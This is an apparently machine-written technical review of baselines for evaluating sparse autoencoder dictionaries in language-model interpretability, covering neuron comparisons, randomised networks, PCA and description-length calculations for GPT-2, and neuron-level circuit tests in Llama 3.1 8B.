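# Baselines for judging decompositions of neural networks: raw neurons, random networks and trivial dictionaries

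## Learned dictionaries, the scores they are given, and what a baseline tests

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what a neural network does by breaking it into parts a person can understand. Since about 2023, much of this work on language models has relied on dictionary learning. Researchers record the vectors a network computes while it processes text, then train a second network to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of thousands or millions. This list is the dictionary, and researchers usually claim that its entries are simpler, or easier to understand, than the network's own units.

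A claim like that is a comparison, so it needs a baseline, which is something researchers can score in the same way as the dictionary but did not have to discover. The baseline can be the network's own units, random directions, the output of an older statistical method such as principal component analysis, or the same dictionary method applied to an untrained network. If one of these scores about as well as the learned dictionary, the dictionary's high score is poor evidence of a discovery.

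### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer usually has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

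An activation is the whole vector at one layer for one token. A neuron is a single coordinate of the hidden vector inside the MLP block, read after the nonlinear function.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why there is more reason to treat neurons as natural units than the coordinates of the residual stream. If a random invertible matrix is applied to a space like the residual stream and undone in the weights that read from it, the network's outputs stay the same while every coordinate changes its meaning, so the original coordinates cannot have been special. This doesn't work inside the MLP block, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. That creates some pressure during training to align meaningful properties with neurons. A neuron baseline therefore makes most sense in the MLP block, since the raw coordinates of the residual stream are,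 on this argument, arbitrary directions.

The incentive often isn't enough. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In the same year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

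### Superposition

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, name superposition as one hypothesised cause of a single neuron responding to unrelated things. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties that it represents) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction.

The geometry allows this. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Formally, an activation x with n coordinates is a sum over m features, with m much larger than n:

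x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each fⱼ is a fixed direction, and each coefficient aⱼ measures how strongly that feature is present in the current token. Almost all the coefficients are zero for any given token. This sparsity is essential because directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other.

In their smallest example, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces false readings of 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. A small negative offset followed by ReLU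 removes all four errors. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, however, the readings before the offset are 0.62 for the absent feature between them and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. The arrangement therefore works well only if such features rarely occur together.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about real language models. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much of their toy results carries over. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem, because Bricken and colleagues constructed a case with polysemanticity and no superposition. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The network's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one context and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favors a neuron that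 responds to two.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations do have this form, recovering the features means finding both the directions and the coefficients from the activations alone. Even with the directions in hand the coefficients are hard to find, since there are more unknowns than equations, and only the assumption that most coefficients are zero makes the problem solvable. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer. Its hidden units are called latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form:

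- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
- Loss, averaged over tokens: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder computes how active each latent is. The decoder multiplies each latent's activity by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Each latent therefore has two parts: the inputs that trigger it, set by the encoder, and the direction it writes, set by the decoder. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the latents' activities, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two.

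This sparsity penalty also shrinks every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strongly active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only the squared error. BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, applies the limit to a batch of B tokens and keeps the kB largest values overall, so one token can use more latents than another. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold that each latent's activity has to exceed.

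Dictionaries are typically much wider than the space they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 512 neurons. The largest dictionary has 256 times as many latents as there are neurons, so it can simplify the description only by having few latents active at once.

The loss doesn't measure meaning or what the network does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents could in theory reflect only structure in the training text and be irrelevant to the network's function. To test this, they deleted individual latents and checked whether the network's predictions changed in the expected way.

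### The scores

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance measures how much of the activations' variation the reconstruction preserves:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E is an average over tokens. The formula includes a very weak baseline, since a method that outputs the average activation for every token scores 0. Perfect reconstruction scores 1. Allowing more active latents generally raises explained variance, so comparing two dictionaries means little unless their L0 is similar.

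Researchers also replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the network then predicts text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that this test makes sense only for a trained network. A network with random weights predicts badly whichever activation it gets.

Whether people can understand a latent is harder to measure. With tens of thousands of latents to judge, researchers hand the work to language models. One model, the explainer, sees passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. The quality of those predictions is the auto-interpretability score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of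 Features in Large Language Models*, compare several ways of computing it, and three of them recur in the literature on baselines:

- **Simulation**, which OpenAI introduced for neurons: the scorer predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths.
- **Detection**: the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
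- **Fuzzing**: the scorer reads passages in which some tokens carry marks and decides whether the marks fall on the tokens that activate the latent.

Fuzzing is more similar to simulation than detection is, because fuzzing and simulation both depend on picking out the right tokens. Detection depends less on position and more on context. Suppose a latent is active on the word "return" only in financial reports, and its description is "the word return". The description would score well under fuzzing, but under detection it would produce false alarms on passages about returning home.

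Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. A simulation score of 0 means no relation, while guessing on a balanced detection or fuzzing test gives 0.5. Heap and colleagues mostly report fuzzing, as the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Korznikov and colleagues report accuracy on a detection test in which half the passages activate the latent. A difference between a dictionary and its baseline within one study is much more informative than a difference between studies.

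Another, more basic limit is that an auto-interpretability score measures how accurate a description is, and a dull description can be perfectly accurate. For example, a latent that is active on every comma and nowhere else should score very well.

Other tests check whether latents are useful. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE benchmarks, includes the three that matter most here. Sparse probing selects the one or few latents whose activity best separates examples of a concept from non-examples, and measures how well a simple classifier can identify the concept from those latents alone. RAVEL, a test of causal editing, copies the values of chosen latents from one subject to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most closely tied to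 one concept and checks whether this worsens a classifier for that concept without worsening classifiers for other concepts.

None of these scores measures simplicity directly. L0 is often used as a proxy for it, but *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations, is a better measure.

### Two precedents: image explanations and probes

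Interpretability researchers had met this problem before SAEs became popular. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that mark which parts of an image mattered to a classifier's decision. The resulting pictures often looked convincing because they traced the outline of an object the classifier had recognised, such as a bird. The researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new pictures with the old. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised the shuffled labels, and compared the pictures again.

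Two of the methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, gave clearly different pictures when the researchers randomised the network, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change however much of the network was randomised, so their pictures could not have been explaining anything it had learned. An edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced very similar pictures to theirs.

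For some other methods, the result depended on the measure. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a sum of gradients by the input image, still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the image remains visible in the product. A rank correlation that ignored the signs of the values also stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A method can therefore depend on the network in a way that a particular score misses, and this may also be the case when an SAE's average score fails to separate a trained network from a random one.

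Every method's output stays the same under some changes to the model or the data. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that researchers should reject a method for any task that requires sensitivity to one of those changes. Someone debugging a network, for example, needs an explanation that depends on the weights, so one that stays the same when the weights are randomised is no help. But sensitivity to the weights does not make an explanation correct.

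A related difficulty arose with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations encode the property, or that the probe learned the task by itself. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

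On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, and only the control task with random tags showed a large difference between them. This baseline can also reverse a ranking. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second on real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 points to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang advised crediting a representation with what a probe finds only when the same probe does poorly on random labels.

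*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that these control tasks look nothing like language. In the control task, "love" is either always a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. The objection is reasonable, and it applies to SAE baselines as well, because a control can test for a particular shortcut only if it can exploit that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that meets this condition. It trains probes on a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a probe might succeed just by recognising how far along the reasoning is. Its control therefore gives each position in the chain a fixed random label, which a probe can learn from position alone.

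### Four families of baseline

The baselines for learned dictionaries fall into four families. Each family rules out a different explanation of a good score, so a dictionary that beats one baseline may not beat another. For example, an SAE that only assigned a latent to each common word could easily beat polysemantic neurons on auto-interpretability, but a simple word list would match it.

Comparing latents with the network's own neurons tests whether a new set of directions was needed. If the neurons score as well as the latents, learning a dictionary brought no improvement that the score measures. Bricken and colleagues checked this by hand for a latent active on Arabic script. The neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the latent was at least not a duplicate of a single neuron.

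**Classical and trivial dictionaries.** These baselines test the possibility that a new set of directions helps but sparse learning isn't needed to find it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Random directions need no data, and a lookup table can store one average activation per token, ignoring context. The comparison needs care because an SAE with 32 active latents can choose a different 32 for every token, whereas PCA cut down to 32 components uses the same 32 throughout. Some of the SAE's advantage therefore comes from this freedom to choose, which a large dictionary of random directions also has.

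**Randomised networks.** Researchers keep the architecture, replace some or all of the trained weights with random numbers, and train an SAE on the result as usual. This baseline follows Adebayo and colleagues' test most closely, and it shows whether a score depends on anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that in many settings the score hardly does. A random network still receives real text and may pass on much of the text's structure. The SAE's latents may describe that structure accurately, but they cannot be evidence of computation that the network acquired in training.

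**Dictionaries with random parts.** These baselines keep the network's trained weights and randomize part of the SAE instead. Korznikov and colleagues freeze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values and train the rest. In a milder version, the directions can move slightly. An SAE is supposed to discover both the directions and the inputs that trigger them, so if a score measures that discovery, a fully trained SAE should beat these frozen versions by a wide margin. A narrow margin would count against the score as a test of learned directions or triggers, though the frozen SAEs are not wholly random, because training still fits the free half to the fixed half.

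## How many bits a trivial description of the activations costs

The length of a description depends on how many latents are active, how precisely each one's strength must be stated, and how many latents there were to choose from. Counting active latents captures only the first of these, while description length measures all three in bits. It can also be computed for codes that use no learned dictionary, so we can directly test the claim that an SAE compresses a network's activations by working out how few bits an unlearned description needs.

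### The two-part message

Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a sender who wants to pass a network's activations to a friend, within an agreed tolerance. For every token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder. The description length (DL) is the total:

DL = bits for the codes + bits for the decoder

The codes grow with every token, but the decoder goes out only once, so with enough data the codes dominate and Ayonrinde and colleagues drop the decoder from their estimates. Their proposal, the MDL-SAE (for minimum description length), is to pick the SAE with the shortest message among those that meet the tolerance. They give a simple upper bound on the codes, per token:

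DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D)

D is the number of latents in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits used to encode one active latent's strength. Naming one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits. At a fixed error, a larger dictionary usually allows fewer active latents (a lower L0), so the shortest message tends to come from a medium-sized dictionary.

Description length and L0 can rank SAEs differently. In one of Ayonrinde and colleagues' examples, an SAE can represent two properties, A and B, with one latent for each or with three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version is a case of feature splitting, and it always has the lower L0 because no two of its latents are ever active together.

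Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently, and the sender codes each latent separately at the shortest average length its frequency allows. Two latents, one for A and one for B, have an L0 of 0.20 and take 0.938 bits per token. Splitting them into three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. If A and B always occurred together, only the "both" latent would fire, the split dictionary would need just 0.469 bits, and splitting would be better on both measures.

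### The GPT-2 example and a misprint

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where an activation has 768 coordinates. The SAE has about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They assume 8-bit numbers but drop the sign bit, because latents are never negative, so B = 7. The result is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token.

They compare this with two extremes. The dense extreme is to send the activation itself, at 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. The sparse extreme is a one-hot code, in which every possible activation has its own dictionary entry and exactly one entry is active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, so D is 50,257 to the power 128. Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits per token for this code, but their own formula gives far less:

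7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits

The printed figure is 7 × 1,999, the product of two terms that the formula adds. With the sum, the SAE's code is still the shortest of the three, but it is 30% shorter than the one-hot code instead of 90%.

The description can be shorter than 2,006 bits. GPT-2's activation at position 10 depends only on the first 10 tokens, so the receiver needs an index into the possible 10-token sequences rather than the 128-token ones. Averaged over all positions, the index takes about 1,007 bits, and the 7 bits for strength are unnecessary if each entry is the activation itself. This code is shorter than the SAE's and has no error, but its decoder is absurdly large, with more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries.

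A sender could restrict the dictionary to activations that occur in the dataset, but would then have to transmit them all as part of the decoder. Leaving the decoder out of the count is therefore safe only if its size is fixed. The SAE's decoder has about 19 million weights, which at 8 bits each add 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens.

The dense figure is slightly too low, because residual stream coordinates can be negative and need a sign bit, which brings the total to 6,144 bits. A much bigger problem is that the codes don't have the same error. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose essentially nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair", but the difference in error makes it more unfair than that.

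### Allowing the same error

We can use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, to calculate how many bits 768 numbers need if the receiver can lose 7% of their variance. The minimum rate is the least information that a reconstruction x̂ must carry about x to keep the error within a set limit. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies the theory to SAEs.

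For a single Gaussian number with variance σ² and an allowed mean squared error d, the minimum follows in three steps:

1. Before the message arrives, the receiver's uncertainty about x, measured as entropy, is ½ log₂(2πeσ²).
2. Afterwards, the only unknown is the error x − x̂. Its mean square is at most d, and no such variable has more entropy than a Gaussian, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πe d).
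3. The message must therefore carry at least the difference, **½ log₂(σ²/d)** bits, and an ideal code can achieve this.

Ayonrinde and colleagues do not make this calculation for GPT-2. If all 768 dimensions had equal variance and each lost 7% of it, the dense code would need 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits per token, down from 5,376. Allowing the dense code the same error as the SAE is enough to reduce the SAE's advantage from a code 3.8 times shorter to one 5% shorter.

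Equal variance is also the worst case. When variance is uneven, the best code uses reverse water-filling on the principal components. The sender chooses a level θ, describes every component whose variance λ is above θ with an error of θ, and skips the rest. The number of bits needed is the sum of ½ log₂(λ/θ) over the components described. For example, four components with variance 1 each need 7.7 bits at 7% error. If one component has variance 3.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, the total variance is the same, but the sender only has to describe the large one, which takes 2.4 bits.

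The Gaussian assumption is conservative too. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian takes the most bits to encode at a given squared error. Any other structure in the activations, including the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, can only shorten the ideal code. A sender who knows only the covariance can therefore achieve the Gaussian rate. If an SAE's code is longer than this, its compression does not show that it captures anything beyond the covariance.

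The Gaussian rate is a limit that codes approach only by encoding many tokens together. A practical sender would round each coefficient to a grid and then compress the rounded values. Rounding adds ½ log₂(πe/6), about a quarter of a bit, per dimension, which raises the total from 1,473 to about 1,669 bits. Compression adds almost nothing, since standard methods such as arithmetic coding come very close to the theoretical bit rate, according to *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding* (2025).

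For the SAE, 1,405 bits is only an upper bound, because it includes the bits used to encode the order in which the sender lists the active latents. *BitSparse* (2026), on storing the sparse activations of ReLU networks, gives a formula that avoids this by adding the entropy of the pattern of nonzero entries to the number of bits needed for their values. For the layer 8 SAE, the formula gives 652 bits for the pattern and 455 for the values, or about 1,107 in total. This is well below 1,473, but GPT-2's variance is far from equal across dimensions.

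### GPT-2's real variances

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that 96.85% of the variance in GPT-2's activations after block 6 lies along the first principal component (PC1). The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token in a sequence.

When one direction dominates the variance, as it does here, an error tolerance of 7% of total variance is almost meaningless. The sender could ignore the other 767 components and describe the first one in about 2.3 bits per token, which would explain 93% of the variance but convey almost nothing about the text. The 2.3-bit figure can't simply replace the 1,473 bits for layer 8, because it comes from a different layer and Ayonrinde and colleagues don't say how they treated massive activations when calculating their 93%.

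Delisle and Tan recommend measuring error outside PC1 separately. Their SAE, which has 3,072 latents with 64 active, loses 14.1% of the variance outside PC1. Keeping the 64 principal components after PC1 instead uses the same number of coefficients but loses 54.5%.

Bits tell a different story. The SAE's sender has to say which latents are active on each token. PCA uses the same components every time, so there is nothing to name, and most coefficients need only about one bit. The sender can afford to describe all 768 of them roughly. Delisle and Tan do not count bits, but their figures show how much variance the leading 64 components hold and how much is left for the other 703. That is enough to put an upper limit on the Gaussian rate at the SAE's level of error:

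| Code for GPT-2 after block 6, at equal error | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| SAE, from L0 (B + log₂ D) | 1,189 |
| SAE, ignoring the order of active latents | 892 |
| PCA, ideal code | at most 905 |
| PCA, rounding each coefficient | about 1,100 |

The second row uses log₂ of the number of ways to choose 64 latents from 3,072, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) gives as the number of bits needed to index an SAE's active latents. The PCA rows include about 8 bits for PC1, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly.

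These numbers are too close to show which description is shorter, though the SAE's clearly has fewer parts. The SAE rows assume 7 bits per strength, but nobody has checked how many this SAE needs. At 5 bits, its better figure would fall to 764. The PCA limit would also fall if the calculation used all the individual variances instead of two group totals.

Two codes with equal squared error can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) constructs two reconstructions with the same error and L0, each of which damages a property that a linear classifier could read from the activations and that the other preserves. In GPT-2, Deshpande trained SAEs that distorted such readouts 10.6% to 11.4% less than standard SAEs with essentially the same error. An SAE and a PCA code could also differ in this way, so a full comparison would also have to check what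 each preserves.

### Sending the token instead

A much shorter code than any of these is possible if the receiver has a copy of GPT-2. The sender transmits the token, and the receiver runs the network to recompute the activation exactly. Identifying one of 50,257 tokens takes at most 15.6 bits, about a ninetieth of the SAE's 1,405.

The number of bits falls further if both sides use GPT-2's predictions to give likely tokens shorter codes. The average code length is then the network's prediction loss, which Delisle and Tan measured at 3.96 nats (5.7 bits) per token on Wikipedia text.

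The receiver needs a large decoder, since GPT-2's embeddings and first eight blocks have about 96 million weights, five times as many as the SAE's decoder. Like the SAE's decoder, these weights are sent only once, so the bits they add per token become negligible over enough tokens. Mencattini and colleagues treat an SAE's parameters as infrastructure that the sender and receiver already share and leave them out of the rate. Under the same rule, the network's weights add nothing to the rate either.

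This code is worthless as an explanation because its decoder is what researchers want to explain, but the bit count does not reflect this. If description length were the only goal, there would be no reason to train an SAE. The case for SAEs therefore depends on some further requirement that excludes the token code.

### What else an explanation needs

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose such a requirement, which they call independent additivity. A description made of several active latents is independently additive if its explanation is approximately the sum of the explanations of the individual latents:

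e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The meaning of each latent should not depend on which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could understand it if they had to account for how the latents in each pair interact. Any linear decoder meets this condition, because each latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction whatever else is active.

This excludes the token code, because a token's contribution at layer 8 depends on the tokens before it, through eight blocks of nonlinear computation. This doesn't exclude PCA, whose decoder is also a weighted sum of fixed directions.

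Ayonrinde and colleagues are inconsistent about raw activations. They call them too entangled to interpret, but in the GPT-2 example they say that sending raw activations still satisfies independent additivity. The second statement is right if independent additivity is only about the decoder's algebra. If it also means that a person can understand each part separately, then whether raw activations satisfy it is an empirical question that a bit count can't answer.

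Requiring **few active parts** would exclude PCA from the comparison above, because its code uses all 768 components for every token. It would not exclude the one-hot code, which has a single active part, or the lookup table of average activations. The table has a linear decoder and uses one active entry and 15.6 bits per token, so it can be faulted only for its error.

**Short labels** matter because people read a latent's description, not its index. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a complete explanation would also have to put the latents into words, but their bit count omits this step. At ten words per label, 25,000 latents would need 250,000 words. This total doesn't grow with the number of tokens, so it becomes negligible in a per-token average, but somebody trying to understand the network still has to read the labels. The table of average activations also meets the requirement for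 short labels, because each of its labels is a single word.

**A comprehensible decoder** would exclude the token code, and probably the one-hot code too, because of its size. PCA would still pass.

No single requirement rules out every trivial code, but together the requirements rule out most. A reasonable comparison would hold the error fixed and include only codes with a linear decoder, few active parts and a dictionary small enough to label. Dictionaries of random directions would also qualify. For a given D, L0 and B, the bound is exactly the same number of bits for a random dictionary as for a learned one, so any advantage from learning would have to appear as lower error or better labels.

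Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of simplicity that may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. In the GPT-2 comparison, the SAE is more parsimonious than PCA, because it has 64 active parts and PCA has 768, but the two are about equally concise. A researcher who says an SAE makes activations "simpler" should therefore say which kind they mean.

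A more efficient code can be harder to understand. Suppose two unrelated concepts nearly always occur together and an SAE can use only one latent. The error will be lower if that latent represents both concepts than if it represents only one. Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that forcing each latent to match a single concept never lowers the minimum L0 needed for a given error, and in some cases raises it. This gives some reason to doubt that the shortest code will also be the most interpretable, even among SAEs.

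### Strokes in handwritten digits

The best evidence that description length can pick out interpretable latents comes from images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of various widths and sparsities on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and kept those that reached the same test error, 0.0150. They rounded the latents' strengths to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and calculated the description length from the entropy of the rounded values. The results fell into three regimes:

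- **Narrow dictionaries with a high L0.** The strengths of the many active latents dominated the cost. The latents looked like small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, like the diffuse patterns that PCA finds.
- **Wide dictionaries with a low L0.** Naming the active latents dominated the cost. The latents looked like whole digits, close to individual images in the dataset.
- **The minimum, between these two.** The latents looked like pen strokes, which many different digits could share.

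Minimising L0 alone would have led to the memorised digits, so description length did better than sparsity here. The success is limited, though, because Ayonrinde and colleagues judge strokes more interpretable from looking at a sample of latents, not from ratings or a test, and they compare description lengths only among SAEs. They compare some latents to PCA components by eye, but don't report how many bits PCA would need at the same error.

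Leaving out the decoder matters more here than in a language model, because MNIST is small. A dictionary of 1,000 latents for 784 pixels, at 5 bits per weight, would add about 65 bits for each of the 60,000 training images. Counting these bits would penalise wide dictionaries and could move the minimum towards narrower ones.

### The missing measurement on language models

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares an SAE's description length on a language model with that of PCA or rounded activations at equal error. Among several papers that come close, Mencattini and colleagues use L0 as the rate, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the latents' strengths. Neither quantity is in bits, so neither can show whether an SAE's code is shorter than a trivial one.

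*Structuring Sparsity* counts bits at a fixed error for DINOv3, a vision model. It compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose latents switch on in blocks. The block dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, partly because naming one block takes fewer bits than naming each latent in it. The comparison doesn't show whether either kind of learned dictionary beats PCA.

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) has the most literal sender and receiver, two AI agents that exchange vectors of 512 numbers. An SAE with 4,096 latents compresses the vectors. Each active latent takes 12 bits for its index plus the bits for its value. The uncompressed message uses 32 bits per number, or 16,384 bits per vector, so rounding alone would shorten it considerably. The paper acknowledges that it did not test rounded or low-rank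 codes at the same bit rate.

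## Learned dictionaries compared with the network's own neurons

A network's neurons already form a dictionary, which needs no further training and reproduces the network's computation exactly. But the neurons seemed to lack clear meanings, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the hidden layer of an MLP block, so their latents and neurons described the same vector. Later work on larger models often compared latents with a different set of numbers, or left neurons out. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this made neurons look much worse than they are. They found that neurons do about as well as SAE latents on a standard test.

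### Which numbers count as neurons

A researcher could use an MLP block's hidden activations, h, as a baseline, or its output, m = W_down h, where W_down is the block's second matrix. The residual stream, to which the block adds m, is a third candidate. Papers have used the word "neuron" for the coordinates of all three.

Of the three, only the hidden activations have a **privileged basis**, meaning that the nonlinear function makes features more likely to line up with their coordinates.

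The choice between h and m can greatly change how many coordinates appear to matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model that Arora and colleagues studied, h has 14,336 coordinates at each layer and m has 4,096. Suppose a behaviour depends on a single neuron. That neuron adds its strength times one column of W_down to m, and the column usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 places, so one important neuron becomes thousands of slightly important output coordinates.

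The same equation shows that neurons already form a dictionary for the MLP output:

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₁₄₃₃₆w₁₄₃₃₆

Each wⱼ is a column of W_down. This dictionary has 3.5 times as many directions as m has dimensions, and its reconstruction error is zero. It is far from sparse by the usual measure, L0, because Llama's nonlinear function hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so nearly all 14,336 entries are active on every token. Arora and colleagues therefore count how many units a particular behaviour depends on instead.

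### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes can be neurons, latents or larger components, and its edges are the influences between them. Arora and colleagues took their test from an existing benchmark on subject-verb agreement. It has four sentence templates:

- a bare subject ("The parents", followed by "are")
- a subject inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers", followed by "like")
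- a subject before a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does")
- a subject before a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have")

Each sentence has a counterfactual partner with the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They measured the logit difference, d, the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its raw score for the other form.

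To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over the dataset. They then computed:

faithfulness = (d with only C intact − d with nothing intact) / (d of the full model − d with nothing intact)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the nodes inside C replaced and the rest left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

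For example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and replacing every node reduces it to 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.1/3.5, or 0.89. If the model without the circuit gives 0.6, completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. Both numbers matter because networks can contain backups. If either of two groups of neurons could produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one group would be faithful, but the model would still work without that circuit.

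Because testing every possible circuit is infeasible, Arora and colleagues gave each node an attribution score, which estimates its effect on d, and built circuits from the k highest-scoring nodes for many values of k. They compared neurons with latents from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. Each SAE they chose has 32,768 latents, eight per dimension, and describes MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream.

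The first experiments used Integrated Gradients, a common way to compute attribution scores. It moves one node's activation in steps from its value on the counterfactual sentence to its value on the original, averages the gradient of d along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change. With these scores, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Using hidden activations therefore removed most of the apparent advantage of SAEs, but SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons.

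### How RelP closed the remaining gap

Arora and colleagues suspected that part of this gap came from the scores. Integrated Gradients can be noisy in deep networks, and their version needed ten backward passes. They switched to RelP, short for relevance patching, which needs one. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence as usual and record every activation.
2. Treat certain quantities as constants, fixed at their values in that run. These are the attention weights, the scale factor by which the model normalises the residual stream before each block reads it, and the factor σ(x) in the nonlinear function x·σ(x).
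3. Apply the half rule, which halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the input multiply each other.
4. Compute the gradient of the logit difference backwards through this simplified model.
5. Multiply each node's gradient by the difference between its activations on the original and counterfactual sentences.

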